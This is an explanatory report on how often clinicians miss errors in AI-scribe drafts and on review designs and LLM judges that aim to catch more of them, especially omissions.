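Radiologists do much better when finding errors is their only task. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave eight people 200 reports from a hospital in Wenzhou. Half had no errors, and the other half contained 120 that radiologists had made in routine work. The table shows the results for both readers in each group.

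| Readers | Share of all errors found | Share of omissions found | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 76% and 80% | 81% and 66% | 0% |
| Junior radiologists | 78% and 82% | 56% and 88% | 1% |
| Non-radiologists | 65% and 67% | 69% and 56% | 13% |
| Non-physicians | 46% and 30% | 31% and 6% | 17% |

Among the radiologists, juniors had both the best and the worst results for omissions, so seniority didn't guarantee a good search. With only 32 omissions in the set, some of this variation is chance. The gap between reviewers with and without subject knowledge was bigger. The non-physicians found fewer errors and raised more false alarms, so a hospital could not simply hand the checking to clerical staff.

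Other radiology studies have found similar rates. Gertz and colleagues planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left–right confusions in a set of 200 reports. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%. Shen and colleagues, cited by Fox's team, found that twelve radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of missing words, with an average of 61.8%. Clinicians in the CARE study, who had the source document beside them, caught 50.4% of omissions.

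These tests are easier than sign-off. The Wenzhou researchers left out reports whose errors could be confirmed only by looking at the scan again, so a reader could find every error from the text. The hospital had also modified all of the faulty reports, which suggests that someone had already caught most of these errors. But at sign-off, a visit note that omits chest pain may read well and contain no sign of the omission.

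Still, the gap between 80% and 33% is too large for easier errors to explain entirely. The radiologists had been told to proofread for mistakes, while the primary care physicians had to reply to patients, and checking the draft was only part of that job. No study here tested the same people on the same errors under both sets of instructions, so the share of the gap due to the task is unknown.

### An illustration with 7,545 notes

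Physicians in the UC Davis pilot produced 7,545 notes with the scribe. If 5.3% of the drafts contained a potentially serious error, as in the assessed sample, about 400 did. The table shows how many faulty notes would remain after review at three catch rates. It is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened at UC Davis.

| Share of faulty notes that reviewers correct | Evidence with a similar rate | Faulty notes corrected | Faulty notes remaining | Remaining per 1,000 signed notes |
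|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Physicians answering messages | 133 | 267 | 35 |
| One half | Physicians signing dictated notes | 200 | 200 | 27 |
| Four fifths | Radiologists proofreading reports | 320 | 80 | 11 |

Even at the best of these rates, 31 physicians would together have added 80 notes with a serious error to the record in two months. Most of those errors may never hurt anyone, because a pharmacist or the patient notices, or the next clinician doesn't rely on the line with the error.

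The starting figure of 400 is a rough estimate based on 19 drafts in a sample of 356, and sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 260 to 620. If the physicians noticed only half of the serious errors, the true total would be about 800. The radiology figure is a share of errors, not of faulty reports, so more than 80 faulty notes would remain if some notes had several serious errors.

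### Following wrong advice

Automation bias has the most experimental support as an explanation, though most of the experiments involve diagnosis, not drafted records. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several of them. In the best known, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. The radiologists saw suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI system, but there was no system and the researchers had chosen the suggestions.

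The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%.

The drop overstates the damage, because correct suggestions may have helped the readers do better than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* makes a fairer comparison, with unaided work. It describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice reduced the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below their unaided performance. The mammography experiment also had far more AI errors than the systems clinics use, and no patient depended on the result. Experience helped the readers in that experiment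 but wasn't enough, since even the very experienced ones misjudged more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

A missing prompt can also mislead people. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The readers seem to have treated the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing was there. A clinician could easily make the same mistake when a draft omits an allergy. But the study was small, its scans were chosen to include many AI errors, and reading a scan differs from reading a note.

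*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult written advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than those who received error-free advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model. The effect on those who read the wrong advice may therefore have been larger than the average effect.

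All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course in using AI, but this did not prevent the effect. As Sánchez points out, the study had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat or not at all.

People may defer to advice from humans as well as from machines. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered about equally in both cases. The interns who copied the line about heparin for five days were trusting a colleague. If people defer to any advice that seems competent, reminding clinicians that a computer wrote the draft may not help much.

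It is less clear how strongly this applies to visit notes. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement. A clinician who has just examined a patient has already formed one, which should offer some protection, but a physician opening a message with a draft reply attached may not have formed one yet. However, a draft note becomes the official record unless someone changes it, whereas physicians in the diagnosis experiments had to give their own answer.

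The evidence for automation bias is more indirect for drafted text. The oncologists' replies moved towards the drafts, and the eye surgeons admitted to letting doubtful advice stand. The two-thirds miss rate in the message study is also consistent with automation bias. But researchers can't prove that the drafts caused those misses without a comparison group of physicians who answered the same messages without a draft, because some of them might also have mistaken the ketoacidosis for a stomach virus.

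### Rare errors

Psychologists have found that people searching images for targets, such as weapons in luggage scans, miss a larger share of them when the targets are rare. Someone who has looked at a hundred harmless bags tends to stop searching the next one sooner. Reliable software could have the same effect on a reviewer. Biro's team suggested this as one reason for the misses in their study. Most of the drafts had no error, which they wrote "may have resulted in vigilance decrement".

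The study could not test that explanation, because all the physicians saw the same mix of four flawed drafts and 14 others. The catch rates above fit it, since radiologists found about 80% of errors when half the reports were faulty, and primary care physicians found a third when 22% of the drafts had errors. But the two groups also differed in their task, training and the kinds of error they faced, so the comparison is weak evidence. A proper test would give similar reviewers the same planted errors among different numbers of sound drafts.

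The rarity of serious errors may also be less of a problem than it seems. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, a clinician who uses a scribe for sixteen visits a day would see at least one such draft on more than half of working days. Minor errors are more common, so the clinician gets regular reminders that drafts can be wrong, though it is unclear whether correcting "she" to "he" keeps someone alert for a wrong dose. The effect of rarity on the review of drafted records is an inference from other kinds of search.

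### Fluent text

Reviewers may miss errors in AI drafts because the prose is good. Clumsy sentences make readers stop, but language models rarely write them. Sarah Preum, one of the Dartmouth researchers who measured how much editing drafts would need, told Patient Care Online (*AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies*, 2026) that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one".

Sánchez calls it plausible that polish makes errors harder to see, but found no study that had tested this directly. The closest evidence on notes is the comparison by Palm and colleagues, in which specialists preferred the AI notes. But those specialists did find the hallucinations, so their preference doesn't show that polish made errors harder to see.

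In the message study, at least 13 of the 20 physicians left in a misspelled medicine name. Because the misspelling is a flaw in the text itself, this also suggests that fluency can't fully explain why reviewers miss errors. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would need to put the same error into a polished draft and a rough one.

### Fading memory

Clinicians who sign without a recording have to compare the draft with what they remember, often from several hours earlier and sometimes from the day before, as in the dictation study.

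None of the planted-error studies above measures the effect of that delay. The physicians who answered messages could reread each message, and the radiologists needed only the report, so forgetting a consultation can't explain what they missed. Reviewers of visit notes would miss additional errors as their memory of the visit faded, especially omissions and errors in exact values.

Researchers could test this cheaply by asking clinicians to review drafts of their own visits after random delays of a few minutes to a day, then comparing the reviewed drafts with the recordings. Until they do, it is a sensible guess that clinicians catch more errors when they sign off sooner.

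### Time pressure

Most clinics are short of time. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians needed over seven minutes to read and absorb a simulated patient record, while a standard appointment with a British general practitioner lasts ten minutes. Reading every patient's chart that thoroughly would leave too little time for the consultation. Biro's team names workload and burnout among the possible reasons for the missed errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and doubtful statements are often hard to check against a transcript.

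The studies here do not compare rushed reviewers with unhurried ones, so the effect of time pressure on sign-off is also an inference. Time pressure probably does have an effect, but the simulations suggest that errors can get through without it. The eye surgeons had time to read the advice they disagreed with and still left it in. In the message study, up to two fifths of the physicians took the time to edit a flawed draft but did not correct the error.

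## Which changes to the review itself catch more errors?

Telling clinicians to take longer over each draft may achieve little on its own. A hospital can also change what reviewers look at, what they have to do before signing, or who else reads the note. Good experiments support some of these changes, though they rarely tested clinicians signing notes. Most of the changes also take extra time, and ambient scribes save only about a minute per visit.

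### Linking each statement to its source

Some AI scribes let the clinician jump from a sentence in the draft to the part of the conversation it came from. In one of them, Abridge, the clinician highlights text in the note and the software highlights the matching passage in the transcript, according to the company's help page *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence*. Double-clicking the passage plays the audio. A doctor who doubts a blood-sugar result of 7.0% in the draft can then hear that the patient said 7.7%, without searching the whole conversation.

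Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) ran the most informative experiment on such links, reported in *Traceable Text*. They had GPT-4 write plain-language summaries of real progress notes and showed each summary beside its note. In the linked version, hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the corresponding passage of the note. Twenty people completed the test, most of them recruited from a university's patient and family advisory council. Each answered four questions, two with links and two without, about summaries that contained GPT-4's own hallucinations.

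Readers answered 70% of these questions correctly with links and 12.5% without. Guessing would have succeeded about 3% of the time, because readers had to tick every correct option out of five. Readers took 1.8 minutes per question with links and 2.9 without. They were about equally confident with or without links, so the readers without them seem not to have realised how badly they were doing.

Without links, clinicians would probably do better than these readers did, so links would have less room to help. A bigger difference is that each question directed the reader to the subject of the hallucination, whereas a clinician reviewing a draft must first decide which statements to doubt. The experiment is good evidence that links make checking quicker and more accurate once someone has decided to check, but it did not test whether links make people check more.

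Links can also be wrong. When doctors reviewed 159 of the links in *Traceable Text*, they found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect, mostly because the summary itself contained a hallucination. A bad link can still help a reader who opens it and sees that the passage doesn't support the statement, but a reader who only notices the link may trust the statement more.

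*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes software that classifies a summary sentence as verified if its similarity to a source sentence is at least 0.70 out of 1. Similarity is a weak test of truth, since "takes aspirin" and "no longer takes aspirin" share most of their words. The 46 clinicians who tried the interface on invented charts rated its usability at 86 out of 100. The study did not measure whether they caught any errors, and two of its three authors work for a supplier.

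In a randomised trial at Duke University, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested an AI tool that searches a patient's chart and cites a source for each claim (*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*). Twenty clinicians and other staff each completed ten tasks, five with the tool and five with the ordinary record. Tasks took an average of 9.7 minutes without the tool and 6.0 with it, including any checking that participants did. Senior physicians, who did not know which results came from the tool, rated those results as no less accurate and somewhat more complete. So a tool with links can save time even when people are told to verify its output. But the trial compared the tool with no AI at all, so it cannot separate the effect of the links from the effect of the search.

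Some hospitals have adopted links without such a test. NYU Langone piloted AI summaries of hospital stays on 100 admissions. Residents edited the AI summaries less than physician-written ones, even though the AI summaries contained more errors, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The hospital then linked every fact in a summary to the original note. The article gives no results for the links.

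There seem to be no published figures on how often clinicians open such links in routine work. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because the links can't help clinicians catch errors if nobody opens them. Suppliers could presumably count the clicks. Even a willing clinician has time to open only a few, since at 12 seconds per check, five checks per visit use up the minute that the scribe saved.

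Links also do little to reveal omissions, since a missing sentence has no link to click. The interface in *Traceable Text* partly remedies this by letting readers hold down a key to highlight every source passage the summary used, then scan the rest for anything important. That is manageable with a 300-word note, but in the transcript of a 15-minute visit, much of the unhighlighted text would be greetings and small talk. Kambhamettu's team did not test whether the feature helps people find omissions.

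### When the recording is gone

If a clinic deletes the recording and transcript at sign-off, as NHS England's guidance allows, the links to them stop working. This need not harm the first review, because the clinician can use the links until signing.

If only the transcript is kept, a reviewer can use the links to find mistakes that the language model made, such as an invented examination, but mistakes in the transcript, such as the orthodontic patient's "ten minutes", would look correct. Keeping both the recording and the transcript for 30 days, as the supplier in the Hawaii pilot did, gives a patient time to read the note and object while someone can still listen to what was said.

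### Asking specific questions

To sign a note, a clinician only has to judge whether it is acceptable overall. A form can include a separate question for each type of error, as in the UC Davis pilot, where Taylor and colleagues asked physicians about four kinds. For omissions, they asked whether the draft left out anything the physician would have included when writing without AI. This question was well chosen because it makes the physician think about what the note should contain instead of only reacting to the draft.

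Physicians took a median of 38 seconds to enter their answers, not counting the time to read the draft. Over 16 visits, that adds up to about 10 minutes, most of the 16 minutes that a scribe saves in a day. Although the physicians had volunteered and received repeated reminders, the median physician assessed only 11 of the 20 drafts requested.

The pilot can't show that the questions helped physicians find more errors, because physicians filled in the form separately from signing and no comparison group reviewed drafts without it. A hospital could test this by attaching the form to a random half of drafts and comparing the signed notes from both halves with the recordings.

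The wording of a form probably matters a good deal. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians in San Diego tried AI summaries of patients' charts. The software required them to mark each summary as positive or negative, and the hospital encouraged them to add comments. They marked 133 of 208 summaries as positive. Some of those summaries still drew comments describing problems, though Kahl and colleagues did not count how many. Across all the comments, physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and false statements 5 times. One comment concerned a heart valve narrowing described as severe in a cardiology note but moderate in the summary.

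Rating scales have a similar weakness, because a clinician can give a note 4 out of 5 without naming a missing allergy. In the Hawaii pilot, Harvey and colleagues had clinicians score their own AI notes from 1 to 5, and 82.5% of the notes received a 4 or 5 for thoroughness.

Specific questions might also lose their effect with use. Physicians at UC Davis found at most negligible problems in about two thirds of drafts, so a clinician who answers the same four questions after every visit will mostly click "no". Questions that need more than a yes or no, such as which medicines changed today, are only a proposal, but they would be harder to answer without thinking, and the clinician could compare the answers with the draft.

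### Leaving the assessment to the clinician

A clinic could let the AI draft the history and have the clinician write the assessment, which explains what seems to be wrong with the patient. Existing products allow something close to this. The scribe in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* could produce either a full note or a single section, such as the history.

Clinicians who write their own assessments can't passively accept the software's diagnosis, and no model can drop a "possibly" from their wording. They can also compare their assessment with the draft. If the assessment mentions breathlessness and the AI's history doesn't, they can see the omission. This should work best when clinicians write the assessment before reading the draft, because a history that leaves out breathlessness could otherwise influence their diagnosis.

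No experiment seems to have tested this division of labour, but the census of three scribes by Fox and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many errors it could prevent. Missing diagnoses made up an estimated 32 of the 265 distinct errors (12%), and a clinician who wrote the assessment would probably have prevented most of them. Writing the plan as well would prevent some of the wrong doses. The invented names, dates and examination findings would remain. All the missing diagnoses came from one product, so a clinic using another might gain less.

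If the clinician wrote the assessment, they would spend some of the time that the scribe saves on typing. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* describes simulated primary care visits in which physicians typed for 329 seconds per visit without AI and 99 seconds with it.

In the same simulation, the AI scribe did not shorten the work left after the conversation, which averaged 209 seconds with the scribe and 155 without. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Physicians without a scribe had done much of their typing during the visit. A clinician with a scribe could also write the assessment during the visit, but would have to look at the screen instead of the patient, which scribes are partly meant to prevent.

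### Planting errors on purpose

People tend to miss targets that rarely appear, so airports add fake ones. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people showed this tendency when about 2% of images contained a target, and real bombs are far rarer.

Many airports therefore use threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe it in detail in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and explosives into the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the fake image. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold.

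Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these fake threats, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of the fakes were also more likely to stop testers who tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint, so the fakes measure a skill that matters. The study had no comparison group of screeners who worked without fake threats, so it doesn't show that the fakes improve that skill.

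In a laboratory experiment, planted targets helped people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. Each student worked through 250 ordinary displays and another 250 with 50 extra displays added. The extra displays contained a T much more often, and students received feedback after each one. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays when the extra ones were included. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, and students took about 8% longer to decide that a display had no T.

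In further experiments by the same team, when students searched for both a T and an O, planting helped more with whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Clinicians who often see planted dose errors might likewise get better at checking doses but not at noticing a missing allergy. A hospital would therefore need to plant omissions too, by deleting true statements from drafts. Becker and colleagues also concluded that planting works by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit. This is a reason to plant errors regularly rather than send clinicians an occasional score.

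To plant an error in a clinical note, the software would have to alter the draft, wait for the clinician to sign, reveal the error and restore the original text before filing the note. Each planted error would take the clinician only a few seconds, but a mistake in the software could be serious. A fake penicillin allergy might reach the patient's record, or a clinician might act on a false dose before signing. There seem to be no reports of a hospital using planted errors as a routine check on AI scribes.

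*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors could find errors planted in medical texts. Two doctors judged 569 texts, some from real hospital notes and others adapted from medical exam questions. About half of the texts in the full test set contained one planted error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug. The doctors knew they were looking for errors, and they correctly judged whether a text had one 80% and 72% of the time. Both identified the faulty sentence, or correctly found none, in about two thirds of the texts. They had no source to consult, but they could detect many of the errors from medical knowledge or from contradictions within the text. So readers can miss planted errors even when the errors are common and the readers are looking for them.

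Planted errors can measure a department more easily than an individual. Buser and colleagues found that a screener's score needed about 100 fake threats to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. If a test with reliability *r* becomes *k* times as long, its expected reliability is

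*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A score with a reliability of 0.7 after 100 fake threats would need about 170 to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9. The airport's screeners each saw more than 1,600. A clinician who signs sixteen AI drafts a day, with planted errors in 3% of them, would see about one planted error every two working days and take most of a working year to see 100. Twenty such clinicians would together see 100 in about two weeks, enough to estimate the group's catch rate to within about ten percentage points.

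### Forcing a pause or a choice

Software can also make signing take more effort. It might disable the sign button for 30 seconds, or make the clinician enter the dose of a new medicine before showing the dose in the draft. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) studied such measures, called cognitive forcing, in people making decisions with AI advice, and reported that the measures reduced overreliance on that advice. The result may not apply to clinicians reviewing notes, because they are checking a page of text rather than making a decision.

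Pauses look like the weaker option. Becker and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which making people wait before answering did not eliminate their tendency to miss rare targets. Showing searchers which parts of the display they had not yet looked at did not help either. Clinicians can spend a pause reading email instead of checking the note. The Swedish scribe already has a compulsory review period, but no published comparison shows whether it helps clinicians catch more errors. A 30-second pause per note would take up eight minutes of a sixteen-visit day.

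Requiring clinicians to enter the dose first seems more useful, because it produces an independent answer that they or the software can compare with the draft. This applies the idea of writing the assessment first to a single fact. It could catch errors only in the facts the software asks about, and clinicians would probably tolerate few such requests per note.

### A second reader

The transcriptionists who corrected dictated notes removed most of the errors before a physician saw them, so a second reader can be very effective when they have the recording and their job is to find errors. It is unclear whether a clinic can afford a similar reader for AI notes.

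In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians caught half of the omissions in AI summaries on their own and 79% with AI-generated flags. Without the flags, they spent an average of 8.4 seconds per source sentence, so a 150-sentence transcript would take 21 minutes. The doctors who validated summaries for Kambhamettu and colleagues needed 10 to 25 minutes for each, although a typical summary had 150 words and its source only 300. Those doctors also had to check the links, so reading alone would be quicker, but few clinics could do either for every visit.

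A second person may still find little. Fox and colleagues cite a supplier's preprint in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of notes, while an automated reviewer reported errors in 24.4%. Some of the extra reports may have been false alarms, and the supplier had an interest in the result. Even so, the gap is a reason not to assume that a second person will find everything the signer missed.

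If the signing clinician catches a share *a* of the errors and the second reader independently catches a share *b*, then together they catch

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

With *a* at one third and *b* at one half, the total is two thirds. The true figure is probably lower, because both readers will tend to miss the same errors, especially plausible ones, and each may check less carefully knowing that someone else will look. Results from visual search experiments are mixed: Becker's team cites one in which adding a second searcher reduced the tendency to miss rare targets and another in which it did not.

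A hospital that can't afford a second reader for every note can audit a sample. For *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, researchers in Melbourne collected the transcript, the uncorrected AI draft and the final note for each visit. An audit needs the same three records. With the recording as well, an auditor could find words that the software misheard.

If each comparison takes 10 to 25 minutes, auditing 100 notes takes 17 to 42 hours. The audit corrects errors only in those notes, usually after someone has signed them. It mainly shows which kinds of error clinicians keep missing, so the hospital can then change the note template, add a specific question or complain to the supplier.

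### Patients reading their own notes

The patient was also at the visit and has a strong interest in an accurate record. In a 2020 survey by Bell and colleagues, cited by Ben Abacha and colleagues, one in five patients who had read a clinical note reported finding a mistake. Of those patients, 40% (about 8% of all the readers) considered the mistake serious. The survey predates today's AI scribes and relied on patients' own judgement of what was wrong. It also can't show what share of mistakes patients catch, because nobody knows how many they missed.

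Patients are well placed to notice errors in their history, such as a relative's illness recorded as their own, and records of examinations that never took place. They may be less able to spot a wrong technical term or the wrong dose of an unfamiliar drug. MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* (2026) retells a Reddit post by a physician assistant on medical leave with a serious illness. They read the AI-drafted notes of their own visits and found wrong dates for the start of symptoms and new problems recorded as long-standing. This is one person's account, and they had training that most patients lack.

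It also shows the main drawback of relying on patients, who normally see the note only after the clinician has signed it, when other people may already be using it. Before the physician assistant complained, other clinicians had copied the wrong details into later notes, and the errors were causing the physician assistant trouble with disability and medical leave. The patient has to report the mistake, and the clinician has to agree to change the record. If the clinic has deleted the recording, the patient has only their own memory as evidence against the signed note.

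Patients can only catch errors in notes they open. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports on a study of 6.2 million outpatient visits at a large American health system, where patient engagement with digital after-visit summaries rose from 20.8% in 2018 to 37.6% in 2023. These summaries tell patients what to do next, so the figures may not apply to full clinical notes. If 38% of patients read their notes and noticed half of the errors in them, they would find only 19% of all errors. The missed errors would be concentrated among people who can't or don't use the patient portal.

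Because the AI draft is ready so quickly, the clinician could read its medicines, allergies and plan aloud before the patient leaves. The patient could then help check them before anyone signs the draft. This would lengthen the visit, and the effect of this practice on errors in AI drafts is unknown.

### Ranking the designs

The table ranks the designs by how strong the evidence is that they catch more errors. Controlled tests on drafted medical text carry the most weight, followed by error counts from real records, then experiments on other tasks.

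| Design | Best evidence | Errors it can reach | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Links from each statement to its source | Controlled experiment on AI summaries, with 20 lay readers | Hallucinations, wrong values and overstated certainty; transcription and speaker errors if the audio remains; few omissions | Seconds per statement checked |
| 2. Second reader with the source | Error counts before and after transcriptionists corrected real dictated notes; small test on AI summaries | All types, except errors that only the earlier chart reveals | Roughly 10 to 25 minutes per note |
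| 3. Planted errors | Laboratory searches for letters; airport data support their use for measurement | Types that resemble the planted ones, including omissions | Seconds per planted error |
| 4. Forced choices and pauses | Experiments on other tasks, with mixed results | Facts that the clinician has to enter before seeing the draft | Up to half a minute per note |
| 5. Specific questions | Physicians answered them for 356 real drafts, without a comparison group | Any type the form asks about, if the clinician remembers the visit | About 38 seconds per note |
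| 6. Patients reading their notes | Survey of patients from before today's AI scribes | Mainly errors in the history and invented examinations, after signature | Mostly the patient's time |
| 7. Clinician writes the assessment | None on drafted records | Missing or overconfident diagnoses, and some omissions from the history | Part of the typing time that the scribe saved |

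## Can a second AI model find what the reviewer misses?

Few clinics can afford a second person to check every note against its source. An AI judge makes a similar comparison for less than 50 cents. The judge is a second language model that is given the draft and its source and told to look for errors. It returns a score, a verdict or a list of suspected mistakes, and the clinician decides what to change.

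An AI judge that works from the transcript can't catch a mistake in the transcript. The clinic also has to run the judge before deleting the transcript.

### Finding wrong statements

Two doctors looked for planted errors in MEDEC, a set of medical texts that Ben Abacha and colleagues built mainly to test language models. The best model of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly classified 70% of texts as having an error or not, compared with 80% and 72% for the doctors.

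Another model, OpenAI's o1-preview, found more of the errors than either doctor but scored lower overall. The published results imply that it flagged about 95% of the flawed texts and 62% of the sound ones. A clinician who saw warnings on most sound notes would soon stop reading the warnings.

Newer models have long since replaced those. Fox and colleagues ran a 2026 judge on 300 of the same texts. At a threshold where it flagged 10% of the sound texts, it flagged 51% of the flawed ones. MEDEC is an unusual test for a judge because it has no transcripts. It also contains no omissions, so a supplier that reports a high MEDEC score has not shown that its judge can find missing facts.

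### Why missing text is harder to find

To test whether a judge catches omissions, researchers need notes that they know are missing a particular fact. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues released a benchmark of 500 pairs of notes on simulated consultations. One note in each pair was complete, as far as the team's checks could show, and the other contained one planted error. The error was an omission in 298 pairs and added or altered content in the other 202.

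Deleting a fact from a clinical note was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. When the team tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed its checks, usually because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

The team then tested eight versions of an ordinary judge, meaning one that assesses the whole note in answer to a single open question. The versions differed in whether the instructions mentioned missing content, whether the model gave a verdict or a score out of 10, and whether it answered once or eight times. For added or altered content, the judges ranked the flawed note below its complete twin in 79% to 94% of pairs. For omissions, they did so in only 50% to 63%. (Ties count as half, so guessing would give 50%.)

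Even those figures overstate how useful the judges would be in a clinic. A clinic has to decide whether to worry about a single note, with no complete copy to compare it with. The judge version that flagged the most notes with an omission flagged 42% of them, but it also flagged 32% of the complete notes.

The likely explanation is that a wrong statement gives the model something to look up in the transcript. To catch an omission, the model has to work out what the note should contain and then notice that it is missing. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark outside medicine in which models were far worse at finding deletions than insertions, even with the original and edited documents side by side. The benchmark paper attributes this to attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates one piece of text to another, because a gap contains no text to relate.

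Rewording the judge's instructions helped only a little. Fox's company already used a judge whose instructions said that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line did not improve detection. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised detection from 13% to 26%, and the judge still flagged 12% of complete notes. The team also used software to search for better instructions, but the best ones it found showed no gain on new notes.

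Using a different model helped, as a judge based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and 2% of the complete ones. It still had the same weakness with omissions, ranking the flawed note lower in 68% of those pairs, compared with 96% of pairs with added or altered content.

### Turning an omission into a question about a fact

Fox and colleagues got better results by replacing the question "is anything missing?" with a list of narrower ones. In one of their test notes, the missing fact was the patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic. The ordinary judge passed the note. The fact-by-fact method works as follows:

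1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. There are about 39 per consultation, and the clindamycin allergy is one of them.
2. Another model removes duplicates and anything the transcript doesn't support, then grades how much each remaining fact matters. It grades the allergy as critical.
3. A model checks the note for each fact and marks it as present, partly present or absent. It marks the allergy as absent.
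4. The software searches the note again for each absent fact, and accepts that the fact is there only if it can quote the passage. It finds no mention of the allergy.
5. The software flags the note because a critical fact is absent, and shows the clinician which fact it is.

Fox and colleagues also tested a cheaper version that does all this in one call. The model follows instructions to list the facts, check each one and score the note out of 10. Any score below 10 counts as a flag. The automated search had written these instructions earlier, but they worked only once the team gave the model enough room to reason through the list.

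| | Fact by fact | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Price per note | 45 cents | About 5 cents |
| What the clinician receives | The missing fact and how much it matters | A score |

Both methods miss most omissions. The single call finds more of them, but it gives the clinician only a score, such as 9, and the clinician then has to compare the whole note with the transcript to find what is missing. A clinician can act within seconds on a message that the clindamycin allergy is missing.

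More reasoning alone does not explain the improvement. On a subset of the pairs, an ordinary judge ranked the note with the omission lower 57% of the time. Letting the judge reason raised this to 67%, and giving it a ready-made list of facts raised it to 63%. A simpler version of the fact-by-fact method, which gives a separate verdict on each fact, reached 79%.

Averaging those verdicts can hide an omission, because one missing allergy among 38 facts barely changes the result. Complete notes covered 95.3% of their facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. With the threshold set to flag 2.1% of complete notes, averaging caught 7.6% of omissions, whereas flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6%.

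Both methods nearly always fail when a fact is missing from its proper place but still appears elsewhere in the note. The fact-by-fact method flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single call flagged 4. A reader could miss the fact even though it is in the note, because the remaining mention was almost always under a different heading. For example, a pharmacist who looks only under "Allergies" would not see an allergy that appears in the plan.

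The fact-by-fact method is also poor at finding hallucinations, because an invented examination does not remove anything from the list of facts. A clinic using it would need another judge to find wrong statements. The single call did not have this problem.

As with the census, the researchers' employer, Composo, has a commercial interest in the results, and they designed the fact-by-fact method they recommend. A physician on the team examined ten notes on which that method and the ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which judgement came from which, and agreed with the fact-by-fact method every time. No clinician outside the team has made the same comparison. The team has published the benchmark, the prompts and the resulting judgements, so others can repeat the tests.

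### Thresholds that failed on real scribes' notes

Each benchmark note had one planted error. Fox and colleagues also ran the judges on 261 notes from their census of three commercial scribes. In that census, 87 of these notes had a verified omission, and no error was found in the other 174.

| Judge | Flagged, of 87 notes with a verified omission | Flagged, of 174 notes with no verified error |
|---|---|---|
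| Best ordinary judge | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Fact by fact | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single call, flagging scores below 10 | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Single call, flagging scores below 8 | 32.2% | 5.2% |

With the benchmark's thresholds, both new methods caught at least twice as many omissions as before, but their false-alarm rates rose seven- or eightfold. Commercial scribes leave out more than one fact per note. The fact-by-fact method marked an average of 2.0 facts per note as absent, compared with 1.1 on the benchmark. The single call had given a perfect 10 to more than 90% of the complete benchmark notes, but to only 56% of the 174 notes here.

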